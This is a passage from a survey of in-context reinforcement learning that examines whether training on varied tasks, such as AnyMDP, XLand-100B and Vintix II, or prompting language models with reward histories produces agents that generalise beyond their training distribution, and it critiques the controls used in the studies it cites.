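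An agent that will act online should also be tested on a third kind of record, made from its own earlier attempts, because self-delusion would appear there. In some of these records the agent's first choices should be random, so that the experimenter can see whether poor early choices still affect its actions after the rewards show that they were poor.

Within each condition, Run and Ding suggest giving the network the same observation with two different valid contexts, much like the control that swaps in another task's record. When the network changes its action, the return has to increase, because a network that copies the collector's route would also change its action. The most useful pairs are therefore those in which the collector walked away from the goal after finding it.

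## Does training on more varied tasks extend the reach?

If an agent can handle unfamiliar records but not unfamiliar tasks, the obvious remedy is to pretrain it on a wider range of tasks. A network trained on 100 tasks can store a good policy for each one in its weights and use its record only to work out which of the 100 it faces. Storing 100,000 policies takes far more capacity, while a procedure for finding a good policy from the record takes the same amount however many tasks there are. Past some number of tasks, the network should therefore learn the procedure instead. Because the procedure doesn't rely on stored policies, it should also work on tasks that pretraining could not have included.

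The last step is doubtful because wider training can raise a test score just by bringing the test tasks into the training distribution. Suppose the training goals in Dark Room at first lie within two squares of the centre, and the experimenter then extends them to three. A goal three squares out, which used to be a support shift, is now a fresh draw from the training distribution. The agent will probably do better there, but only because its training now covers such goals. The stronger claim predicts that the agent will also do better on goals along the walls, which neither version of the training included. Testing that claim requires tasks outside both the narrow and the wide distribution.

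The distinction may not matter in practice, because an agent doesn't need to work outside its training distribution if that distribution can cover everything the agent will encounter.

### Many descriptions of one problem

The easiest way to get more tasks is to make the existing ones look different to the network. Kirsch and colleagues did this in work from 2022 and 2023 with random projections, which multiply the network's inputs and, for agents, its actions by random matrices. In Dark Room, one such matrix might turn the position $(x, y)$ into $(x + 2y,\ 3x - y)$. The agent on square (3, 2) then observes (7, 7), and one step to the right changes this to (8, 10). Under another matrix, the same step produces different numbers. The network can't memorize that "right" increases the first number, so it has to learn from its record what each action does.

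But the underlying problem stays the same. If the matrix is invertible, every policy in the original room has a counterpart in the projected room that earns the same return. The goal is just as far away and stays in one place, and the agent still has to search for it. The geometry is also partly preserved, since a step to the right always adds (1, 3) to the observation. The number of tasks is a poor measure of variety, because a million projections of one room would count as a million tasks even though an agent could handle all of them with one rule for finding and revisiting a reward.

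### Random tables

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, randomise the decision problem itself. Their generator, AnyMDP, produces tasks with numbered states and a few actions. A table gives the probability of each next state and the average reward for every state and action. Filling such a table with independent random numbers tends to produce trivial tasks, so AnyMDP adds some structure:

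1. It ranks the states from worst to best in a random order, so a state's number reveals nothing about its value.
2. It limits how far up the ranking one step can lead, and makes random actions more likely to lead down than up.
3. It divides these transitions among the actions, so that different actions tend to lead to different states.
4. It builds the average reward from several random parts.
5. It discards tasks that fail certain checks, such as whether the top state is worth enough more than the starting states.

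The average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$ is

$$\mu(s,a,s') = r_1(s') + r_2(s,a) + v(s) - v(s')$$

where $r_1$ tends to favour higher-ranked states and $r_2$ is a random cost or bonus for the action. The two $v$ terms can make a single step look better or worse than it is, but they largely cancel over a long path, since each state's $v$ is subtracted on arrival and added on departure.

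The second rule makes the tasks hard. Wang and colleagues prove that, under random actions, the chance of being in a state falls exponentially with its rank. If each rank were half as likely as the one below, a state 20 ranks up would be about a million times rarer. An agent will almost never reach the best states by luck, so it has to build on partial progress.

The OmniRL agent trained on 512,000 of these tasks, each with 16 to 128 states and five actions. Each task supplied one record of 12,000 steps, for about 6 billion steps in all. As in DPT, the labels are optimal actions, but OmniRL gets a label for every step of a record.

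The records mix several kinds of behaviour, including random, greedy and optimal, and a tag beside each action identifies the kind. This resembles the earlier proposal to use different symbols for an expert's actions and the agent's own, but the tags don't fully separate the two. OmniRL's own actions are tagged "unknown" at test time, and in training that tag also replaced about 15% of the ordinary tags, including some on optimal actions. Removing the tags reduced performance whether OmniRL started with no record, a mediocre one or an expert's.

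### Ten thousand tasks

To measure the effect of variety separately from the amount of data, Wang and colleagues trained four networks on 128,000 records each, all from tasks with 16 states. The records came from 100 different tasks for the first network, 1,000 for the second, 10,000 for the third and 128,000 for the fourth, so the number of records per task fell from 1,280 to one.

The table shows how well the networks predicted the optimal action as they read further into a record, measured by the reduction in each network's loss relative to its loss at the start of the record.

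| Training tasks | Best reduction, new tasks | Steps to an 80% reduction, training tasks | Steps to an 80% reduction, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | 880 | Not reached |
| 1,000 | 38.0% | Not reached | Not reached |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

(Wang and colleagues stopped some runs early, so the 1,000-task network might have reached 80% on its training tasks with more training.)

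They interpret this as a change from task identification to task learning, and say it requires at least 10,000 tasks. The speeds support that interpretation. The network trained on 10,000 tasks was still faster on those tasks than on new ones, presumably because it recognised some of them, but this advantage was gone with 128,000 tasks. When training went on too long, the networks with up to 10,000 tasks also got worse on new tasks while still improving on the old ones. Performance on new tasks peaked after 2,000 training iterations for the 100-task network and after 72,000 for the 10,000-task network, so a network can apparently learn a procedure and then lose it as it memorises its training tasks.

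The figure of 10,000 comes from tests with one generator and one size of table, and the change happened somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. The experiment also measured predictions on existing records, so it doesn't show how well the networks would explore. Most importantly, the "new" tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. The result therefore shows how many tasks a network needed to handle that generator's distribution, but not whether training on more of them helps outside it.

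### What breadth costs

On their own training tasks, the network trained on 128,000 tasks needed about six times as many steps as the one trained on 100 to reach the same relative improvement. Wang and colleagues describe long adaptation as a drawback that comes with generality.

A simple search problem shows why training on more varied tasks can slow an agent down. Suppose the goal is always in one of ten known squares and an agent can check one square per step. It finds the goal after 5.5 checks on average. An agent that considers all 80 squares equally likely needs 40.5. Now suppose the wide training distribution puts the goal in the ten usual squares 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 70. An agent that has learned this checks the usual squares first and needs only 9.5 checks on average, yet can still find a goal anywhere. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from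 treating unlikely tasks as likely. A designer can add rare tasks and keep most of the speed by not giving them too much weight.

This also casts doubt on part of the measured slowdown. On *new* tasks, the 128,000-task network took 5,100 steps and the 10,000-task network took 3,900. Yet both groups of tasks came from the generator, and a network that fitted the generator's distribution perfectly would have the lowest possible average loss at every step. More training tasks shouldn't make such a network slower on new tasks. The difference may come from measuring each network against its own starting loss, or from unfinished training, since the largest run was still improving when it stopped.

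Wang and colleagues recommend judging agents by their performance late in a long test, because a short test favours narrowly trained agents. But late performance alone would be a strange standard for this field, because an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm also performs well eventually, and pretraining is meant to reach that performance sooner.

### Outside the generator

Wang and colleagues also tested OmniRL on environments that AnyMDP did not generate, including Dark Room, bandits and several tasks from Gymnasium, a standard library of test environments. They also tested a version of OmniRL trained on Garnet, an older generator of random decision processes that doesn't make good states hard to reach. The table gives each learner's best score, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. The number in brackets is roughly how many steps the learner took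 to come within 1% of its best score.

| Environment | OmniRL trained on AnyMDP | OmniRL trained on Garnet | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyMDP, 64 states | 91.3 (7,700) | 47.1 (6,600) | 83.7 (1.1 million) |
| Garnet, 64 states | 80.4 (8,000) | 87.3 (7,400) | 98.7 (614,000) |
| Bandit, five levers | 82.5 (103) | 46.6 (33) | 92.1 (100) |
| Dark Room, 10 by 10 | 91.7 (2,800) | 75.6 (20,800) | 89.0 (31,100) |
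| CliffWalking | 100 (3,000) | 63.0 (29,000) | 100 (3,100) |
| FrozenLake, slippery | 79.5 (7,700) | 31.3 (11,800) | 96.0 (208,000) |
| Pendulum | 73.4 (33,000) | 0.0 | 90.2 (2 million) |

(CliffWalking and FrozenLake are grid games with places the agent must avoid. The Q-learning here includes a bonus for rarely tried actions.)

This is the best evidence so far for the strong claim. Dark Room is an empty grid in which every move works the same way from every square. AnyMDP would almost never produce such a task, yet OmniRL came close to optimal on it. An agent that could only choose among stored tasks would have no policy for it. The comparison with Garnet also uses tests outside both training distributions. Training on AnyMDP gave the better result in each of the last four rows, although both generators randomise transitions and rewards.

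A weaker version of the less generous explanation is still possible, because the training distribution may have moved closer to the tests without containing them. Wang and colleagues plotted the transition tables of several Gymnasium tasks and found the same banded structure that AnyMDP imposes, with high-value states that random actions seldom reach. They present this as support for the generator's design, but it also means that AnyMDP resembles the test environments in a way Garnet doesn't.

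The procedure OmniRL learned seems to work best on problems like those it trained on. A bandit has only one state, so it should be easier than anything in OmniRL's training, but OmniRL scored 82.5 on the bandit task, lower than on tabular tasks with 64 states. Q-learning did better in about the same number of pulls. Q-learning also did better on Garnet tasks, though OmniRL reached its best score much sooner.

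Wang and colleagues describe OmniRL in their conference slides as two orders of magnitude more sample-efficient than standard reinforcement learning. That is right for new AnyMDP tasks, where Q-learning took about 140 times as many steps as OmniRL. But Q-learning took only 11 times as many in Dark Room, and almost the same number in CliffWalking.

OmniRL could also start from another agent's recorded episodes. Given 100 episodes of random behaviour, it did better over its own first 20 episodes than conservative Q-learning (CQL) in all four environments tested. By episodes 180 to 200, CQL was slightly ahead in all four.

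To prepare these tests, the experimenters divided Pendulum's continuous observations into 60 numbered cells, rescaled its rewards, and added penalties to other games. They report that suitable rewards were important for OmniRL to work. Their Dark Room seems to have had penalties too, because a random agent's return in the 10 by 10 room was −15.07, whereas the usual room can't give a return below zero. If OmniRL needs rewards that look like those it was trained on, it hasn't learned a fully general procedure.

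The length of the training records was another limit. A network trained on records of 12,000 steps got gradually worse at predicting optimal actions after about 80,000 steps, so Wang and colleagues trained it further on records of 512,000 steps.

### Nearly 30,000 sets of rules

Generated worlds with objects and rules are another source of varied tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), discussed earlier in the comparison of first and later attempts, trained in one such world, XLand, in 2023. Hoppmann and Scholz present AdA as the culmination of a series of landmark methods that includes RL², and they attribute its abilities partly to distillation and an automatic curriculum. Because AdA combined so many techniques, its success can't show how much the variety of tasks contributed.

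*XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) is a training dataset recorded in a grid version of this world. Each task has a goal and up to nine hidden rules. For example, a rule might make two objects vanish when the agent puts them next to each other, leaving a new object that another rule requires. The agent sees only a 5 by 5 area. The dataset contains 28,876 tasks and about 113 billion transitions, with 32 learning histories per task. Collecting it took 50,000 GPU-hours.

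Nikulin and colleagues built this dataset mainly for AD and DPT, but found that common in-context methods trained on it struggled to generalise to novel and diverse tasks. The dataset has nearly three times as many tasks as the 10,000 that sufficed for small AnyMDP tables, so this threshold evidently doesn't carry over to other kinds of task. These tasks have hidden rules, partial views and long chains of actions, so the network has more to work out from its record.

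How the data was generated may also matter. Ordinary training often failed on the hardest tasks, so Nikulin and colleagues first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the rules visible, then trained it further on each task separately. The learning histories therefore show an already trained agent adapting to a single task rather than an agent learning from scratch. The researchers also removed tasks on which the final return was below 0.3. A model trained on the remaining data gets little practice on the tasks that were hardest for the agents that generated it, though it isn't clear how much this contributed to the poor results.

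### Vintix II and its 46 held-out tasks

The first Vintix model used AD to train on several domains at once. It adapted well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. Its successor, *Vintix II*, presented at ICLR 2026, uses DPT instead and adds an output layer that can represent several good actions for a continuous control. It trained on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, driving, and heating and cooling for buildings, with a dataset of about 710 million steps, 3.2 times as many as its predecessor's.

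Given demonstrations from an expert, the new model improved on the old one's normalised return by 63% on the five new task types in Meta-World, 17% on two-handed manipulation and 4% on simulated robots with altered physics. These gains are hard to attribute to more varied training tasks, because the method and the data changed together. They also measure how well the model uses an expert's demonstrations, which is easier than learning from its own attempts.

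*Vintix II* also reports tests that began with an empty context. In the next table, 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is the demonstrator's.

| Domain | What is new at test | Scores from an empty context |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | Setpoints of 80–100, after training on 0–75 | 1.0 on all five |
| Simulated robots (MuJoCo) | Gravity changed by 10%, thicker surrounding fluid | 1.0 on ten robots, 0.8 on one |
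| 2D physics puzzles | Six new puzzles | 0.0 to 1.0, mean 0.33 |
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | Five new types of task | 0.0 to 0.6, mean 0.18 |
| Two robot hands | Four new types of task | −1.3 to 0.3, mean −0.48 |

The high scores are from tests that changed one or two physical settings, and the low ones are mostly from tests with new types of task. The same contrast appears within Meta-World. With new goal positions for the 45 familiar task types, the model reached 85% of the demonstrators' performance without a demonstration.

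Even the perfect scores may not reflect any learning. The training data contained only one version of each simulated robot, so the model had no examples of inferring gravity from a robot's movements. The demonstrators' scores fell when the physics changed, from 1,000 to 222 for one pendulum. These demonstrators had learned by imitation from an existing dataset, and the same ones seem to have supplied the reference scores for both the original and altered robots. If so, a score of 1.0 on the altered robots means only that the model matched a policy that had not adapted.

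Industrial control tests extrapolation, since every test setpoint lies above the training range. But the scores don't show whether the model inferred the setpoint or whether similar behaviour works for every setpoint.

In several other domains, the test tasks also differed only mildly from the training tasks. The building tests used mixed weather after training on hot and cool weather, and the driving tests rearranged familiar kinds of road. With demonstrations, the model reached 92% of the demonstrators' performance on the building tasks and 102% on the driving tasks. In a set of humanoid movements, one of the three held-out tasks also appears in the list of training tasks.

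*Vintix II* trains on about 21 tasks per domain, far fewer than AnyMDP's ablation suggests using. Its results fit a model that recognises familiar tasks and tolerates small changes. The paper doesn't test the effect of training on thousands of tasks per domain.

### Building in a way to use the record

A designer can also reduce the need for varied data by building part of the procedure into the network. An *induction head* is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and retrieves what came after it. Transformers can develop such heads during training, but in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) build them in from the start. Their added layer searches the record for earlier occurrences of the last $n$ states or the last $n$ complete steps. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so another network first converts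 each one into a 4 by 4 grid of codes, and two images match only if all 16 codes are the same.

After training on 100 pairs of locations in Key-to-Door, the modified AD was near-optimal on unseen pairs, while ordinary AD levelled off well below the optimum. Zisman and colleagues calculate that the modified version took 27 times less data than the original AD needed. Neither version could generalise in Dark Room from only ten training goals, so AD still needs varied training tasks with the extra layer, though less variety than without it.

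Both versions had the same limit on training steps. The scores are estimates of the best result from a given number of random settings. That best result is measured on the unseen goals themselves, so both methods look better than they would on a separate test.

All the tests used the same rooms with different goals, though using few training goals makes them harder than the usual split. With 20 training goals among 80, about 30% of test goals away from the walls have no neighbouring training goal, compared with about 0.1% in DPT's split. The layer also builds in the assumption that what happened last time in a situation is a useful guide to what will happen now. That suits a room with a fixed goal, but it might help much less where exact situations seldom recur, and it could mislead the agent after the goal has moved. Varied training is supposed to remove such assumptions from the network,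 whereas this method adds one that happens to be right for many tasks.

### Comparing the shifts

The results look inconsistent if one compares only the scores, but they make more sense when grouped by what changed between training and test.

| Change at test | Study | Training tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tables from the same generator | Wang and colleagues | 512,000 | 80% to 95% of optimal |
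| New pairs of familiar locations | Zisman and colleagues | 100 | Near-optimal with the added layer |
| New tasks with hidden rules | Nikulin and colleagues | 28,876 | Common methods struggled |
| One setting beyond its training range | *Vintix II*, industrial control | 16 | Equal to the demonstrators |
| New types of task for the same robot arm | *Vintix II*, Meta-World | 45 | 18% of the way from random to demonstrator |
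| Human-designed environments converted to tables | Wang and colleagues | 512,000 | 73% to 100% of optimal |

(The training tasks for *Vintix II* are those in the same domain.)

OmniRL's 73% on Pendulum is better evidence about reach than the perfect scores in industrial control, because Pendulum came from outside the family of training tasks. The Meta-World results for new goals and new types of task are more useful together than separately, because they come from the same model and robot.

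Training on more varied tasks has not yet enabled these models to handle inputs and outputs of a new shape. OmniRL accepts at most 128 states and five actions. *Vintix II* has a separate input and output layer for each format in its training data, and one of the held-out two-handed tasks used a format that wasn't in that data. The model couldn't attempt the task and was assigned a score of 0.

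## Language models, whose training distribution is unknown

Large language models accept any task someone can describe in words, so they don't have OmniRL's problem with inputs of a new shape. They can also take a record of their own attempts and rewards as input while their weights stay fixed, so they are candidates for in-context reinforcement learning without special pretraining. But it is much harder to tell whether a task is new to them.

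Each kind of shift defined earlier compares the test tasks with a training distribution. Anyone who has the training set can list the goals a Dark Room agent practised on. Nobody outside the developer can make such a list for a typical commercial language model, and even a full copy of its training text wouldn't be enough, because nobody has divided that text into tasks. A model can also learn something about a task from text that isn't an example of it, such as a web page about bandit problems or a forum thread about a puzzle. So outsiders can't check that a task was held out or calculate a nearest-training-task baseline.

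The prompt also reveals much of the task. A Dark Room agent has to find the goal by moving around, but a language model told to boil water in a text game can infer before its first action that a stove would help.

### Why later attempts can be better

A language model whose results improve over ten attempts at the same puzzle may have learned from reward, changing its later answers because of how the earlier ones scored. It may instead have known the solution from its training text and needed a few attempts to recall it, or it may just have had more chances. A model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten, even though its tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than its first. Self-correction can also improve results, since a model may find an arithmetic slip by rereading its answer, whatever reward the answer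 received.

False rewards should stop improvement that depends on reward, but not improvement from recall or extra sampling. Giving the environment new rules prevents the model from recalling a stored solution, and running an equal number of independent attempts shows how much improvement comes from extra attempts alone. A model can also learn during the test from other parts of its record, such as a message that a command failed, but this isn't evidence of learning from reward.

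### Scores as the only feedback

*Reward Is Enough* claims that reinforcement learning emerges while a language model is answering prompts. Its procedure, ICRL prompting, is simple:

1. The model reads the task and writes an answer.
2. A scorer gives the answer, or each step of it, a number labelled "Reward".
3. The next prompt contains the task, the earlier answers with their rewards, and an instruction.
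4. The instruction alternates between asking for a completely different answer and asking for one that earns a higher reward. In another version, the model decides which to attempt.

The first test used 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers and, under a separate prompt, scored each step by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. Methods with repeated attempts got 50 per puzzle, and a puzzle counts as solved in the table if any attempt was correct.

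| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One short answer | 6% |
| One long answer with self-correction | 47% |
| Independent attempts, with a perfect checker | 49% |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises its answers in words) | 47% |
| Reflexion (the model reflects in words on its rewards) | 44% |
| ICRL prompting, alternating instructions | 90% |
| ICRL prompting, model's choice | 84% |

Self-correction helps a lot here, since one long answer did about as well as 50 independent ones. If every puzzle had a 6% chance of success per attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve 95% of them. They solved 49%, so on about half the puzzles the model hardly ever reached a correct answer by starting afresh. Recall can't easily explain why ICRL prompting did better, because a model that remembered the solutions could have used them in its independent attempts too.

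One of the paper's example prompts shows how rewards might help. Given the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, an earlier answer had added 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracted 13 to get 6, and then added 6 and 4. The first two steps had received the top reward and the last had received 0. The next answer only has to change the last step to 6 × 4 = 24. But the rewards came from GPT-4.1 itself, so they added no outside information, and a model might have found the same correction by rereading the answer without them.

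The controls suggest that reward matters, but they don't isolate its effect. Performance fell when all rewards were zero, as mentioned earlier, and when the prompt kept only the last three attempts. Asking for a different answer each time, with no rewards, did much worse than the full method, so variety alone doesn't explain the result. However, that control also removed the instruction to improve on earlier attempts. None of these controls used false rewards, which worked nearly as well as true ones in Kwon and colleagues' experiments.

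The paper also gave past answers random rewards of 1 or 10 and measured how much Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, attended to each answer. Of the model's 2,048 attention heads, the units that determine which parts of the text it draws on, 597 showed a significant correlation between attention and reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The rewards evidently affect the model's processing, but with 500 observations per head, a correlation of 0.09 is significant, so many of these effects could be tiny.

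Results on the other tasks were less dramatic. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, ICRL prompting reached an average best score of 88 out of 100, against 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for independent attempts. In one example from the game, the model reused the two commands that had earned it 69 points, but it also repeated a command that the game had already rejected. In creative writing, an automated judge preferred ICRL prompting's passages to Reflexion's 59% of the time. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 80% of the AIME problems with ICRL prompting and 83% with Self-Refine, although the paper describes ICRL prompting as consistently better than its rivals.

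### Looking for an error signal inside Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) searched the activations of Llama 3 70B for a *temporal-difference error* as evidence of learning. This error is the gap between what an action now appears to be worth and what the agent expected, which is essentially the bracketed term in the SARSA update.

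In the first task, the model chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again. Only the second choice earned points, so the model had to learn which first choice led to better rewards. Actions in the first seven of 30 episodes were random, so the model had to do little of the exploring itself. The large Llama model often found the best route, while a version with 8 billion weights stayed near chance. Q-learning described the large model's choices better than a rule that considered only immediate reward.

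The researchers then trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few active features. They compared these features with the errors that a Q-learning algorithm would make on the same experience. The best-matching feature, in layer 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the errors, so it accounted for about a third of their variation.

They set the feature to zero while Llama played, because a correlation doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Returns fell, and Llama's choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the layer's least correlated feature did not make the choices less like Q-learning. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a small grid, and its predictions were worse when the rewards were random. Removing four matching features also made the predictions worse, while removing control features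 barely changed them.

A third task, which had no rewards, suggests that the features do more than register surprise. Llama processed a random walk through a hidden network of words, and its features correlated with temporal-difference errors at up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for surprise at the next word.

The intervention is good evidence that Llama's choices depended on something like an error signal, which neither recall nor extra sampling would predict. The control is weaker than it looks, though, because a feature that doesn't correlate with the error may hardly be active, and removing it would then change little whatever it represented. A control feature with similar activity would be better. The autoencoders were also specific to these tasks, so they can't show whether the same signal operates elsewhere. The first task is a variant of a well-known psychology experiment, so the study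 is better evidence of how Llama learns than of how far that learning extends.

### Bandits with names on the levers

Bandits allow a direct comparison with standard algorithms. Early results were poor. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that only one of 32 prompt designs led to robust exploration (recounted in *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026). That design used GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a summary of past results prepared outside the model.

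Gurjar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, over 500 pulls. At the usual settings for randomness in its answers, its regret was 87 to 90 out of a possible 100, compared with 18 for UCB and 26 for Thompson sampling. At the least random setting, it never pulled the best lever in the second half of 18 of its 20 runs. Making its answers more random cut its regret to 35, and generating several candidate actions and choosing among them cut it to 29. In preliminary tests for *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), simply asking models to explore efficiently did not improve their performance.

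Newer models can match UCB on an easy problem, but the names of the levers affect how well they do. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a bandit whose levers paid 75, 50 and 25 every time. They named the levers with random strings, with the correct labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best lever) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

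| Learner | Random strings | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1, which sees no names | 0.15 | – | – |

With correct names, Qwen's regret of 0.00 shows that it chose the best lever almost immediately. A test that used only those names would have made it look like a perfect learner. With swapped names, it mostly kept pulling the worst lever, although pulling each lever once would have revealed their order. The scores with random strings are also less impressive than they seem, because the rewards had no noise. An agent that tried each lever once and then kept pulling the best one would have a regret of 0.15 over ten pulls.

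*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated collecting evidence from using it. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some blocked at times, and then names the biased one. An optimal player succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, and the best models did about as well as people.

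Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working at length before answering, mostly helped with the final judgement. Across eight models, it reduced the loss from misreading evidence by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from choosing uninformative buttons by 3.0. Several models then read the evidence at least as well as people, but all of them chose buttons less well. These results suggest that language models may need more help with exploring than with using what they find, although the task isn't quite a bandit because the button presses earn nothing. Most of the models in these studies were small or dated from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

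### How unbalanced training creates a preference

Swapped names cause trouble because ordinary text gives a model good reason to expect that something called "Highest" pays best. *Connect the Dots* shows how a similar preference develops in the two-action problem described earlier, where the agent sees rewards of (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6). The policy is

$$P(\text{action 1} \mid z) = \sigma\big(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2\big)$$

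where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the rewards it sees, the $w$ and $b$ terms are trainable, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The difference $b_1 - b_2$ is a preference that applies whatever the agent sees.

Training moves these numbers in the direction that increases average reward. The next table shows how fast the sum in brackets changes at the start, when all four numbers are zero. A positive value favours action 1.

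| Training mix | When it sees (0.6, 0.4) | When it sees (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | +0.0010 | −0.0010 |
| 95% and 5% | +0.1135 | +0.1115 |

With balanced training, each change favours the better action. With unbalanced training, the agent becomes more sensitive to what it sees at the same rate, because the two values still differ by 0.002. But a general preference for action 1 grows over 100 times as fast as the 0.001 by which each value differs from their average.

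The paper proves that the agent eventually overcomes this preference if its weights can grow without limit, because once it nearly always picks action 1, it can improve only by using what it sees. But in a simulation with an 80/20 mix, the preference still overrode the evidence after 800,000 updates. *Weight decay*, a common technique that keeps weights small, can make the preference permanent. In the paper's calculations with one decay setting, a 60/40 mix did almost no harm, while a 70/30 mix produced a strong fixed preference.

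Language models are far more complicated, and most of their training consists of predicting text. The analogy is still useful, because people who can't see the training mix can't know which preferences a model already has before a test.

#### Training a model to take notes

In its main experiments, *Connect the Dots* trains language models to learn across a sequence of related tasks. After each task, the model writes a short hint that it reads before the next task. As in RL², training rewards each step for its effect on later tasks as well as the current one.

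In one environment, the model crosses a grid with holes using four actions whose directions change from one environment to the next, so it can't know at first which action moves it where. If there are holes on three sides, its first move fails 75% of the time. Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on the first task of a sequence from 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. The gain between the first and fourth tasks grew from 10 percentage points to 31.

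The trained model also improved on larger grids and on two kinds of task it hadn't seen in this training, one of which used a simulated computer terminal. But when the terminal tasks differed from one another, the model did no better on later ones than on earlier ones, so its higher scores there aren't evidence that it learned from one task to the next. Notes can even make performance worse. In another environment, where the task is to find efficient routes through a grid, Qwen3.6-27B did better on its first task than on later ones until it received this training.

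### Substitutes for a held-out set

A tester who can't inspect the training data can generate rules after the developer has finished the model. One *Connect the Dots* environment generates random recipes for combining elements with names like "lqlrr". Ten elements form 55 pairs, counting each element paired with itself. If five of those pairs work, there are about 3.5 million possible sets of working pairs. The tester can also calculate how well anyone could do without a record of earlier attempts, and a reliably higher score must come from using one.

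Four actions can be assigned to four directions in only 24 ways, so the hole-avoiding model probably practised with all of them. In the grid, the model can also work out the controls by watching its position change, without using reward. Even with millions of possible recipes, new rules don't control for strategies the model learned in training. It may have read, for example, that players of crafting games should keep a list of failed combinations. Once a generator is public, later models may also train on it.

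Renaming objects and actions removes the help that familiar names give, but a model may still recognise the structure of the task. In one version of their prompt, Austin and colleagues told the model that the task was a bandit, which could remind it of standard advice. A lower score after renaming doesn't prove that the model relied on recall, because random strings may be harder to keep track of.

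Reversing the rewards tests whether a model can abandon an expectation, but changing their sign introduces a new clue. Austin and colleagues also used rewards of −25, −50 and −75, the original rewards minus 100. The best lever and the differences between levers stayed the same, so UCB would make the same choices, but the language models explored much more. Keeping the numbers and changing which action earns them is safer. If the tester only ever swaps the best and worst levers, a model could succeed by doing the opposite of what the names suggest. Randomly drawing one of the six ways to assign names to the three levers for each run avoids this.

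Tasks dated after a model's training cutoff protect against memorised answers, provided that later rounds of training didn't include newer text. The model may still be familiar with similar tasks, and testers need new tasks for each new model. *Reward Is Enough* gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its cutoff and asked it to write their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine scored 0.45, and ICRL prompting scored 0.59 after 200 rounds.

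This is the paper's best evidence of learning from reward, because the model couldn't have known the exact wording. But the reward was calculated from the hidden answer, so each score showed how close the attempt was to it. Few real tasks provide such feedback. Recall also doesn't penalise length, so the model may have raised its score partly by writing more. Shuffling the scores between attempts and limiting every abstract to the same length would show how much of the improvement came from using the reward to find the right content.
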